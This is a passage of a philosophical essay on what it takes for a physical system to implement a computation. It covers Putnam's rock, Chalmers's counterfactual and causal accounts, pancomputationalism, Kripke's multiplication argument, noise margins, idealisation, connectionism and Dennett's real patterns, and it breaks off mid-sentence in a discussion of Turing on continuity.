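The philosopher John Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word-processing program. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation, such as one that requires causal relations among program states, would probably exclude the wall, but his main argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* does not depend on the wall example.

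Searle's deeper objection begins with a contrast between computers and carburettors. A carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, and nobody thinks one could be made out of pigeons. But theorists say that a computer could be made out of pigeons, or out of cats, mice and cheese, because it needs only parts that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concluded that computational states "are assigned to the physics" by an observer rather than discovered in it. Similarly, we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but none would function as a chair until someone used it as one. A computer from a shop has a user who treats its states as symbols, but a brain has no such user unless we imagine a little person inside it who reads its states.

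In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston draws a milder conclusion from similar considerations. On this view, computers do literally compute, but only because someone has labelled their internal states, so computing is not a property for natural science to discover.

One of Curtis-Trudel's examples supports this up to a point. A circuit outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the circuit computes "and". If we swap the labels, the same circuit computes "or", and nothing in its physics favours either choice. But no labelling of the two voltages can make the circuit compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, even with a different scheme for each wire. This is because the circuit produces one voltage for three of the four input combinations and the other voltage for the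 fourth, while "exclusive or" divides the combinations two and two.

Chalmers replies to Searle that an observer can choose which of several computational descriptions to use, but whether the system satisfies a given description is an objective matter. Searle accepted that we might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of a text editor, but he denied that the pattern would amount to computing unless someone interpreted it. A computationalist who thinks that causal patterns in the brain explain thought could accept Searle's use of the word "computation" and lose little. But this works only if the patterns are special to brains and similar systems, and Putnam's theorem may imply that they are universal.

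### What would have happened otherwise

In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) tries to separate standard from nonstandard models of computation. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, one of his two complaints about mappings like Putnam's is that they are made after the fact. Normally we decide what a device's states stand for, let it run, and learn something from the result. Putnam had to know the sequence ABABABA before he could group the rock's states, so he could not have learned anything about the automaton from the rock.

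Copeland's other complaint is that the mappings leave out what would have happened in different circumstances. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if its output becomes its next input, it goes through 0101. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock is a NOT gate with feedback on the simple mapping account. But if the rock were at temperature T in the evening, it would cool down instead. A counterfactual account requires the system to go into the right next state whenever it is in a given state, not just on the occasion we watched, so on this account the rock is not a NOT gate.

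Putnam's rock fails this test too. If something had jolted it at 12:03, it might have gone into a maximal state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that its being in state a determined that state b would follow, but Chalmers points out that Putnam relied on information about outside influences during the next minute. The rock also has to match the automaton's table for states that the automaton doesn't enter on a particular run. If C is such a state and the table has a line from C to D, it must be true of the rock that it would go into D if it were in C, but Putnam's recipe doesn't specify any physical state for C.

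Chalmers found a simple way to meet these requirements. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton in which states A and B lead to each other, as do states C and D. With the dial at 1, let odd ticks of the clock count as A and even ticks as B. With the dial at 2, let odd ticks count as C and even ticks as D. If the system were at an odd tick with the dial at 2, it would go to an even tick with the dial still at 2, and so from C to D. Every line of the table therefore holds counterfactually, provided the clock never runs out of states.

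Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain something like a clock, perhaps in patterns of radioactive decay, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial. So a rock could be a NOT gate with feedback, though not because the sun warms it. He takes this to show that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to them.

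Adding inputs helps less than one might hope. If a system records every input it receives, each history of inputs puts it in a different physical state, and we can map each of these states to the state the automaton would have reached. The device that always prints 0 then implements the prime-tester once we attach a recorder and a dial. Chalmers remarks that two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if they carried video cameras and dials.

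Some also object that counterfactual conditions are too strict. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, defends the simple mapping account and argues that no device could satisfy all of a Turing machine's counterfactuals. Even a Turing machine that only adds one stroke to a row works for rows of any length, but every physical device fails when the row is long enough. A calculator limited to six digits cannot add a million and a million. Schweizer asks how many unused inputs a device must be able to handle, and finds no principled answer. This is a problem for anyone who says that a physical system fully implements a Turing machine. It is less of a problem for finite automata, because a device can satisfy all of the finitely many lines in their tables.

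The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different worry, about consciousness. If someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a computing system, this changes what the system would have done in some other situations, but nothing that actually happens in it. Maudlin found it implausible that such a change could alter or end a conscious experience, and he concluded that consciousness does not depend on computation. His argument does not apply to computational accounts of reasoning, because a blocked connection may well change which problems a person can solve.

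### Causes and separate parts

Causal accounts of implementation require each physical state to cause the next. The warming rock fails this requirement because the sun, rather than the rock's being at temperature T, causes it to reach T+1.

Schweizer objects that this would also exclude the clerk with pencil and paper on whom Turing modelled his machine. As an example, he takes a machine that adds one stroke to a row of two, and he writes down its tape and state at the start and after each of the seven steps. He considers this written sequence a physical implementation of the machine, although no line in it causes the next. Anyone can check that the sequence is correct without knowing how it was produced, just as a logic teacher can mark a proof without studying the student's brain.

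Chalmers can answer that the system is the clerk together with the paper. If a mark had been different, the clerk would have written something different next, so the system has the causal structure, which runs through a person. The finished page lacks this structure and only records a run. Chalmers makes a similar point about a videotape of his life, which could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system. Schweizer replies that performing one computation requires less than fully implementing a machine. That may be true, but people who claim that the brain implements a machine usually mean that it could also have handled other inputs.

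Requiring a system's states to cause one another does not rule out the trick with the clock and the recorder, since their states do so. Chalmers therefore replaces the ordinary finite automaton, whose states have no inner structure, with a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of substates, one for each component. Its table specifies how each component's next substate depends on the present substates and the inputs. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the table specifies, for every combination of substates and inputs in the table.

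A Turing machine is easy to describe in this form. For the machine that adds one stroke, let each square of the tape be a component. A square is blank or has a stroke, and the scanner is either elsewhere or on that square in state q1, q2 or halt, so each square has eight possible substates. A square's next substate depends only on its current substate and those of its two neighbours. A physical implementation for rows up to a certain length would be a chain of regions, each with eight distinguishable conditions. Whenever a region has a stroke and the scanner in q1, it must keep the stroke and cause the region on its right to take over the scanner in q1, whatever that region contains. This must hold for every region in the chain, including those the scanner never reaches on a given run. Neither the warming rock nor the rock with a clock and a dial has regions that interact like this.

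One could still cheat by letting every component record the system's whole previous state. But in a system with three components, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. An automaton complex enough for a mind would have far more components, and a system built this way would outgrow the universe in as many steps as a brain takes in a fraction of a second. Chalmers admits that such a system would satisfy his definition if it could exist, and he leaves open how to exclude it.

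He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict. A computer with virtual memory may store the same item in different places at different times. But if any overlap were allowed, the requirement would become as easy to satisfy as the one for ordinary automata.

Oron Shagrir argues that even under these stricter theories, a single system can implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this for a future computer that runs two sufficiently sophisticated AI programs. It is harder to accept for a human brain, and we cannot use a theory of implementation alone to determine which of the brain's automata is the person's mind.

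### Which states belong together

Putnam's state a groups the rock's conditions in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, which have nothing in common except their role in his mapping. Godfrey-Smith proposes, in an argument mainly about functionalism, that physical states may count as one computational state only if they are physically similar. Under this requirement, the warming rock is not a NOT gate, because its state 0 includes T and T+2 but leaves out T+1, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

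This matches what chip designers do when they group voltages by how close they are. But things can be similar in one respect and not in another, and Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural groups that could settle what has a mind. Virtual memory also raises a difficulty, since the physical states that store one item may differ a lot. Godfrey-Smith suggests combining his condition with the requirements about causes and parts.

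In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini try to replace such intuitions with a more exact test, the "robust mapping account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The account has three conditions. The system must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation, its transitions must match those of the computation, and each physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it corresponds to. The warming rock fails the third condition. If we know only that the NOT gate is in state 1, we can't tell whether this is its first 1 or its second, but we can tell from a thermometer reading of T+3 that it is the second.

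The same condition seems to exclude Chalmers's clock and recorder, because a tick number or a complete list of inputs reveals much more than the automaton's present state. Anderson and Piccinini hold that their account also covers what was right in the demands for counterfactuals, causes and similarity. But the exact temperature of a working chip might also reveal how long it has been running, so the test must depend on which physical variables we consider.

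### Representations and functions

Many philosophers of mind think that a computation must also be about something. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Shagrir (2006) argues that which computation a system performs depends essentially on what its states represent. On this view, whether the circuit computes "and" or "or" could depend on what its voltages represent in the larger system.

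Whether the warming rock passes depends on what counts as a representation. Its temperature does not stand for anything in the way a word does, but it correlates with how long the sun has been shining, and on some theories a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. If those theories are right, requiring representations excludes very little, because they are everywhere. A stricter notion excludes the rock but needs its own defence. Painting a picture and recording a speech both involve representations, but few people would call either one computing, and there is no agreement on which uses of representations do count. The mathematical theory of computation does not need representation, since our machine adds a stroke in the same way whether the strokes stand for numbers, sheep or nothing.

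Piccinini's own proposal is the mechanistic account, on which a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do, and one of the system's functions is to process states according to a rule. The states don't have to represent anything. The rule must concern only differences between states that could equally well exist in another material, as when the positions of cogs replace voltages. The rock in the sun has no parts with functions, so on this account it doesn't compute.

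The mechanistic account's appeal to functions also allows for mistakes. If a faulty computer gives the wrong answer to a sum, a causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other mathematical function. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to do what it is supposed to do, which is how its owner would describe it.

The drawback of Piccinini's view is that it needs an objective account of what things are supposed to do, and Schweizer thinks there is none. He argues that a computer's purpose comes from its designers, and that talk of a brain's purpose is a human interpretation of natural selection, which is only some organisms leaving more offspring than others. But biologists routinely distinguish a healthy heart from a failing one, so if this is a problem for Piccinini, it is also a problem for physiologists. In a discussion under his post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*,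 Piccinini adds that a process must be usable to count as a computation, since a function is a contribution to an organism's goals. This brings him closer to Searle than one might expect, although the user can be the organism itself.

### If everything computes something

Counterfactual and causal conditions rule out the claim that everything computes nearly everything, but they don't rule out limited pancomputationalism, the view that everything performs one computation or a few. On Chalmers's account, every system implements an automaton with one state, and most systems implement one with two. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, note that the counterfactual account is usually thought to imply that every deterministic physical system computes some function, although Copeland tried to avoid this result. Some physicists go further and hold that the universe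 is fundamentally a computer.

Under limited pancomputationalism, different systems perform different computations, so some computational claims still have content, but the bare claim that the brain computes has almost none. Psychologists adopted the computational theory because they thought computation was something special that would explain thinking. If livers and hurricanes compute in the same sense as brains, computing cannot explain why brains think and livers do not. Piccinini finds the view preposterous, and asks why nobody has ever shown how a rock performs a nontrivial computation in any useful way. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, adds that people who say everything computes cannot explain what they mean by pointing to things that do not, so they need to say what it would take for something not to compute.

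Defenders reply that the particular computation a system performs explains its behavior, not the mere fact that it computes. On their view, a rock and a laptop both compute, but they perform very different computations, which is why only the laptop can sort a list. The reply seems right as far as it goes. Everything has a temperature, so having one explains nothing, but an oven's particular temperature can explain why the bread burned. Anyone who says the brain implements a computation should therefore say which one.

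It is difficult to single out the computation a physical system performs, because a moderately complex system satisfies indefinitely many computational descriptions. One can describe a brain or a galaxy using larger or smaller spatial cells, longer or shorter time steps, and different kinds of automata. A limited pancomputationalist must either accept that the brain performs all of these computations or find a reason to single one out. Piccinini argues that most of these descriptions only model the brain, rather than identify computations it performs.

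Anderson and Piccinini also object to the idea that a system's computation is simply its causal structure. Even in a computer circuit, most of what the particles do has no counterpart in the computation, and engineers have to ignore it when they map voltages to 0s and 1s. If a computational description leaves out so much of the causal structure of a device built to compute, a computational description of a rock can hardly capture the rock's causal structure.

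### Counting cards and counting computations

Curtis-Trudel accepts, for the sake of argument, that every system implements every computation, but denies that this makes computational descriptions trivial. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. With other units, such as half-cards, we could get many other numbers. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because someone who asks how many cards there are has already settled what to count.

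Curtis-Trudel argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups its physical states and gives each group a mathematical value. Putnam needed a new scheme for each automaton. Once we fix a scheme, whether a circuit computes "and" is an empirical question, and the answer may be no. Engineers have good reasons to choose schemes that make a device reliable and useful, and neuroscientists to choose schemes that fit what they know about the brain's structure. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini's book, Curtis-Trudel concludes that we may not need a general line between systems that compute and those that do not. Causal, mechanistic and semantic conditions would then be competing suggestions about which descriptions best serve particular scientific aims.

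In a reply published alongside the commentary, Anderson and Piccinini agree that one system can have many computational descriptions, but they do not think Putnam's descriptions resemble counts of cards. Each way of dividing a pile into parts gives exactly one number, and that number is an objective fact about the pile divided that way. They say Putnam's groupings are arbitrary and capture nothing about how the rock is built or how it changes.

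The rock seems to be a worse case than the cards. Curtis-Trudel says that with a fixed labelling we can predict that the rock will be in state A next if it is in state B now. But to tell whether the rock's present maximal state belongs to group b, we would have to know in which minute of Putnam's run it occurred, and then we would already know what comes next. By contrast, a person can count half-cards without knowing the total in advance.

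The appeal to scientific aims also works better for some versions of the slogan than for others. A psychologist explaining how people judge distances can choose a labelling scheme for that purpose and ignore the rest. But whether someone is in pain does not depend on what a psychologist wants to explain. Chalmers demands an objective account of implementation because he takes having a mind to be an objective matter. Suppose that being in pain consists in implementing a certain automaton, and that a rock implements it under some labelling scheme. We can't deny that the rock is in pain just because scientists have no use for that scheme. So anyone who holds that having a mind is just implementing the right machine needs restrictions on implementation that don't depend on anyone's purposes.

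## Realising a machine only approximately

Accounts of implementation usually require a physical system to go into the right next state every time. No computer meets that standard, because voltages drift, parts wear out and memory is limited, yet we still count laptops as computing machines. So the fact that brains are also noisy and finite is no objection to the slogan that the mind is a Turing machine. The important question is how far a system can depart from a machine's table and still count as implementing it.

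### Machines that click

Turing raised the difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He classed digital computers as discrete-state machines, which jump between clearly distinct states. He added that strictly speaking there are no such machines, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through intermediate positions between off and on, but for most purposes we can forget about them. His example of a discrete-state machine was a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A table with three states and two inputs describes the wheel, even though the wheel passes through every angle in between.

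We can ignore the angles in between because small errors do not grow in a discrete-state machine as they can in the universe at large. There, Turing wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Even with a real discrete-state machine, reasonably accurate knowledge of its state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state any number of steps later.

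Electronic circuits use noise margins to keep small errors from accumulating. A noise margin is the amount by which a voltage can stray without changing the next component's output. Suppose a gate puts out 0 volts if its input is below 2.5 volts and 5 volts if its input is above. If a disturbance adds 0.2 volts to a 0, the next gate receives 0.2 volts and puts out 0 again. When the same thing happens at each of 1,000 gates in a row, the error at the end is still 0.2 volts, because each gate removes one disturbance before the next arrives.

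Suppose a voltage passes through 1,000 analogue stages, each of which adds its own error. The errors are typically 0.01 volts, a twentieth of the disturbance in the digital circuit. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of stages, to about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3 volts. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 10 volts. No later stage can remove the error, because 2.3 volts is as valid a signal as 2.0.

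Digital gates occasionally fail. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 volts, a 0 crosses the 2.5-volt threshold about once in 3 × 10³⁵ steps. With a standard deviation of 0.5 volts, it does so about once in 3.5 million steps, so a gate running a billion steps a second would make nearly 300 mistakes a second. The same circuit can therefore be an almost perfect realisation of a table or a useless one, depending on how noisy its surroundings are. A gate switching from 0 to 5 volts also passes through 2.5 volts, so designers use a clock to make sure other components read the voltage only after it has settled.

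Schweizer takes Turing's remark to show that discrete states are a convenient fiction, which we project onto continuous processes when we choose where to draw the lines. He is right that the exact lines are up to us. An engineer could define "0" as anything below 1 volt or anything below 2, and the circuit would work just as well. But the gate turns 0.2 volts and 0.4 volts into the same output, and anyone with a voltmeter could discover this physical fact without knowing what the circuit was for. The rock warming in the sun does nothing similar, because nothing pulls its temperature back towards a few fixed values. Noise margins therefore give us a reason, independent of anyone's purposes, to group physical states together, though whether neurons have noise margins is a separate question.

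The approximation is in the voltages. A reading of 0.2 volts is only approximately 0 volts, but it represents the digit 0 exactly. As long as no disturbance exceeds the margin, the sequence of digits matches the machine's table exactly.

### Memory that runs out

The other idealisation in a Turing machine is its unlimited tape, and noise margins do not help with that. Turing said the computer then working at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits, which gave it about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Because that number is finite, the Manchester computer was strictly a finite automaton. Turing saw no theoretical difficulty in a computer with an unlimited store, because only a finite part would be in use at any time and we can imagine people adding more as required.

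The difference between bounded and unbounded memory matters even for school arithmetic. Kripke explained why in a 1984 lecture on functionalism, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) summarises from a transcript. A finite automaton can add two numbers if it receives their digits in pairs, starting from the right. To add 47 and 38, it takes 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then takes 4 and 3, adds the 1 and writes 8. It only has to keep track of whether it is carrying, so two states are enough for numbers of any length.

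But no finite automaton can multiply numbers of every length. For example, an automaton with 100 states that receives digits in the same way cannot multiply 10²⁰⁰ by itself. The answer is a 1 followed by 400 zeros. After the automaton has read the two 1s, it receives only zeros, and it must write another 199 zeros and then a 1. With only 100 states, it has to return to an earlier state before it reaches that 1. Since its input never changes, it then repeats the same loop and writes zeros forever. An automaton with more states can multiply longer numbers, but it will still fail once the numbers are long enough.

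If people are finite automata, then strictly speaking nobody can multiply. The usual reply distinguishes competence, which is what someone's procedure would achieve without limits on memory and time, from performance, which is what the person actually does. A child who only knows the answers up to 12 × 12 by heart could not work out 13 × 14 even with more paper. A child who has learned long multiplication has a method that works for numbers of any length, and only a lack of paper, time or patience stops her. Similarly, a laptop can use the same multiplication program whether it has 8 gigabytes of memory or 16. Calling the laptop a Turing machine means that it follows a table of instructions that would still work with a longer tape, and that its tape happens to be short.

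### Multiplying and nultiplying

Kripke objected that this reply assumes what it has to prove. Let N be a power of 10 safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product of two numbers if both are less than N, and 0 otherwise. Nobody will ever do a calculation for which multiplication and nultiplication give different results. We therefore need to explain what makes it true that a calculator, or a person, is multiplying rather than nultiplying.

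We cannot show that the calculator is a multiplier by saying that it would give the product for larger numbers too if it had more memory and did not malfunction. A calculator malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and its physical properties do not determine what that is. A calculator that returns 0 for an enormous input is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier but working correctly if it is a nultiplier. We therefore have to know which program it is running before we can decide which of its outputs are mistakes. The philosopher Jeff Buechner develops this argument at length in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012).

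The problem also arises with small numbers. Suppose a worn circuit makes a calculator answer 54 to 7 × 8. The calculator is either a faulty multiplier or a machine that correctly computes some other function. If it came from a shop, we can settle the matter by asking what its designers intended. Kripke asked what we could say about a machine that "just fell from the sky". Nobody designed the brain, and functionalists generally do not want to assume a divine designer, so they cannot appeal to a designer's intentions to settle what the brain computes.

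Burgess, like Schweizer, doubts that evolution can take the designer's place. Even if Piccinini is right that organs have biological functions, it is unclear how a brain could have the function of multiplying rather than nultiplying, since no ancestor benefited from the difference.

Kripke's objection, unlike Putnam's argument about the rock, still applies when everyone agrees which voltages count as 0 and 1 and which states cause which. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Buechner extends this objection to computers in general and concludes that we may never know exactly what computers are unless someone solves the problem.

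Stabler (1987) thinks the problem is much smaller. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, he argues that a very minor and natural elaboration of the standard account of computing a function avoids both Kripke's criticisms and circularity.

The machine's parts may offer a way out. An engineer can describe a chip's operating conditions, such as a supply close to 5 volts and a temperature between 0 and 70 degrees, without mentioning multiplication. She can then test each gate under those conditions. A nultiplier would need some arrangement of parts that compares its inputs with N, and if the circuit contains none, we have good reason to say that it multiplies. Kripke could ask why these conditions are the normal ones, given that a chip at 200 degrees also behaves in some regular way. He could also point out that a computer with more parts than the universe has particles would not multiply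 anything, because it would collapse under its own weight. So we have to imagine adding memory while ignoring some laws of nature, and choose which ones to ignore. Still, examining the parts excludes many rival functions that we could not exclude from the answers alone.

Another reply is that multiplication is the simplest function that fits the answers. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would need interpreting, which would raise the same doubts. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal instead to distinctions in nature that do not depend on us. Burgess compares this idea to a diamond-cutter's tapping. A few imprecise taps make the crystal split along one of its own planes, and the plane then determines which further taps would be accurate. Burgess finds the idea incredible but has no argument against it.

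Kripke's objection is strongest against the claim that a brain realises a machine with infinitely many possible inputs. It is weaker against the claim that a brain realises a certain finite automaton under stated conditions, because investigators could in principle check every line of the automaton's table. But such an automaton does not compute multiplication, which is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

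### An inexact description or a different system

"Approximately a Turing machine" can mean two things, and Norton (2012) distinguishes them in *Approximation and Idealization*. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one being studied.

His example is a body that falls through air. If the resistance is proportional to the speed v, then dv/dt = g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. A body that starts from rest has the speed

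v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

The formula v = gt is nearly right when k is small and the fall has just begun. With g = 9.8 metres per second per second and k = 0.1 per second, the true speed after one second is 9.3 metres per second, and the formula gives 9.8. After ten seconds the true speed is 62 and the formula gives 98. As a description of the falling body, v = gt is an approximation. A second body, introduced as falling in a vacuum so that v = gt is exactly true of it, is an idealisation.

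We can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and discarding the imaginary system, but we cannot always turn an approximation into an idealisation. An exponential law describes the growth of a colony of bacteria better and better as the colony gets larger, but it does not describe an infinite colony, because both sides of the equation would simply be infinite. In other cases an infinite system exists but has the wrong properties. If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but the infinitely long shape that results is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

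The Turing machine is an idealisation of this kind, the limit of a series of computers with the same program and ever more memory. Some of its behaviour is what the series would lead us to expect. If each computer adds numbers correctly up to some length, and these lengths increase without limit, the Turing machine adds numbers of any length. But a computer with finite memory, fixed rules and no new input must eventually either halt or return to an earlier complete configuration and repeat itself forever. A Turing machine, unlike any computer in the series, can avoid both, for example by printing strokes further and further to the right.

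Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a 0. We can determine this for a computer with finite memory by simulating it until it halts or repeats a state. Turing's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, so anyone who applies it to brains needs to show that it also holds for a finite system. But the simulation would usually take too long, since a machine like the Manchester computer might run for 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps before it repeated a state. The theory of Turing machines can therefore be a better guide than the theory of finite automata to what we can find out in practice about a finite machine.

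Norton remarks that a clay brick can be an idealisation of a wooden block when we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats. Eliasmith gives an example of a similar limit for Turing machines. Two devices both work out whether an approaching object is friend or foe, but one takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. They compute the same function, and they might even realise the same machine table, since a table does not specify how long a step lasts. But if the object is a foe, it may attack before the slower device has finished. A Turing machine might therefore be a good idealisation of how someone does long division but a poor one of how they catch a ball.

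### Symbols as Newtonian mechanics

A laptop departs from its table only when something breaks or the memory is full, but minds might depart from any table of symbolic rules much more often. Smolensky (1988) argued for a view of this sort in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Connectionist models are networks of simple units, each with a numerical level of activity. A unit's activity depends on the activities of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. The whole network changes according to a differential equation, and it learns by changing the connection strengths.

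According to Smolensky, a beginner who consciously follows instructions one at a time behaves, to a good approximation, like an ordinary computer running a program. But he hypothesised that skilled and intuitive thinking, which includes perception and fluent speech, has no complete, formal and precise description in terms of the concepts people consciously use. On this view, exact laws hold only for the units of a connectionist network, and a single unit does not stand for any such concept. Rules and symbols describe the same process approximately, as Newtonian mechanics describes a world that obeys quantum mechanics.

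He illustrated this with a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each current, voltage and resistance has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others correspond to combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. The questioner fixes the values given in the problem, and the other units change their values hundreds of times until the network settles. With a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always gives the answer that Ohm's law requires, as if it contained the law.

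Under other conditions, the network no longer resembles a rule-follower. With too little time, it sometimes settles on a wrong answer. If the questioner supplies contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, whereas a strictly logical system could deduce anything from the contradiction. Smolensky described the network as a "quantum" system that looks "Newtonian" under the right conditions.

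Smolensky acknowledged that a digital computer is also a continuous system that simulates a symbolic machine. It differs from his network in how much the symbolic description leaves out. A laptop's noise margins prevent small variations in voltage from changing the digits, so we can predict its output from the program alone. In Smolensky's network, small differences in activity can change the answer, so we can predict it exactly only by describing the individual units. By this standard, the laptop realises a symbolic machine, while the network only resembles one.

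In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbolic expressions. They held that a network might at most show how a brain implements those operations, much as a circuit diagram shows how a computer implements a program. They also argued that the appeal to competence does not suit networks. Lengthening a Turing machine's tape leaves its table unchanged, but adding memory to a network by adding units changes the connections, and so the machine itself.

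Smolensky agreed that it would be a "genuine defeat" for his approach if symbolic programs described intuitive thought exactly and completely. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to explain mistakes. Young children often say "went", then switch to "goed", and later return to "went". One explanation is that the child learns the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely for a while. In a network model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the connections that produce "went" are strong enough while the child knows only a few, mostly irregular verbs. They are no longer strong enough once the child meets many regular verbs, and they recover only with practice. Both accounts fit the order of events, so this example does not settle the disagreement. Smolensky said that he was formulating his approach rather than arguing for its scientific merit.

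Smolensky's comparison with physics may also be unwelcome to defenders of symbols. If quantum mechanics is true, Newtonian mechanics is strictly false. Similarly, one might conclude that if Smolensky is right, intuitive thought contains no symbols or rules, however useful it is to talk as if it did.

### When an inexact description states a fact

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) resists this kind of conclusion. He describes a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Someone then changes some of the dots at random. By Dennett's test, the bars are still there if one can describe the picture in fewer than the 900 bits it takes to list every dot. If nine dots are wrong, one can describe the bars briefly and list the exceptions at 10 bits each, which takes little more than 90 bits. If a quarter are wrong, listing the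 exceptions this way would take 2,250 bits, but a better code can still describe the picture in about 730. If half are wrong, no saving is left, so by this test the pattern is gone.

On this view, a pattern is real if a more efficient description of the data exists, whether or not anyone has found it. An inexact description can therefore state a fact. Scientists often accept some errors to get a simpler description, as engineers do when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

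Dennett applies the idea to Turing machines using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. A group of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. One can build a universal Turing machine out of gliders and other such patterns. One design, which can also reproduce itself, would occupy about 10¹³ cells.

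Suppose the machine is running a chess program. We can predict its behaviour by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out a good move. The second method is far quicker but riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Dennett thinks that we predict one another in the same way when we attribute beliefs and desires, and that the success of these predictions is enough to make beliefs real.

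His test also gives the right result for Putnam's rock. We have to list minute by minute which of the rock's conditions count as state A, so the description is no shorter than a record of the conditions themselves. With a laptop, a short program lets us predict billions of changes in voltage. The test also partly helps against Kripke. "It multiplies, with occasional errors" is a shorter description of an old calculator than a list of everything it has ever done, and "it nultiplies" is longer than "it multiplies" because we have to specify N.

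But which description is shorter depends on the language, and in a language with a single word for multiplication the advantage might be reversed. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since proposed a more exact criterion for real patterns, using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another. This makes the measure precise, but it still depends somewhat on the programming language.

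Dennett accepts that the data may not single out one machine. Two people might predict a device's behaviour with different machine tables. Both allow for some errors and do much better than chance, but they disagree about which events are errors. Dennett says that the question of which Turing machine the device really is "has no answer". Kripke had treated a similar result as an objection to functionalism, but Dennett thinks we should expect it when two patterns are present in the same noisy data.

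Fodor held the stricter view that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists in the brain in a purer form, and the noise comes from separate causes such as lapses of attention. Some patterns do arise this way, including Dennett's bars, which a program printed perfectly and then added noise to. But Dennett also produced similar bars from a blurred picture in which black dots were just more common in some places. He repeatedly applied a process that made all the dots in a small window take the majority colour, and this created sharp edges that were not in the original. So a regular pattern in what people say and do does not by itself show that the brain contains a regular symbolic process.

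Dennett's conclusion is easier to accept for some mental states than for others. We may be able to tolerate two equally good accounts of someone's beliefs that disagree about a few of them. But suppose a person's brain fits two machine tables equally well, and the person is in pain according to only one of them. It is much harder to accept that there is no fact about which table is right.

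## Simulating a system approximately

A Turing machine might be able to simulate the brain even if the brain does not realise any machine table. Turing defended a similar claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in reply to the objection that brains, unlike digital computers, are continuous.

### Turing's reply on continuity

*Alan Turing and Neural Computation* reports that Turing implied in a 1947 lecture that brains are digital computing machines. In 1948 he thought they were probably continuous, though "very similar to much discrete machinery". By 1950 he was certain that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. One might infer that no discrete-state machine could mimic a nervous system.

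Turing accepted the premise but replied that the difference would not show in his imitation game. In this game, now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to work out which is which. To illustrate the reply, he replaced the brain with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solves equations by means of continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what an analyser would type if someone asked it for the value of π. But it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random with probabilities such as these:

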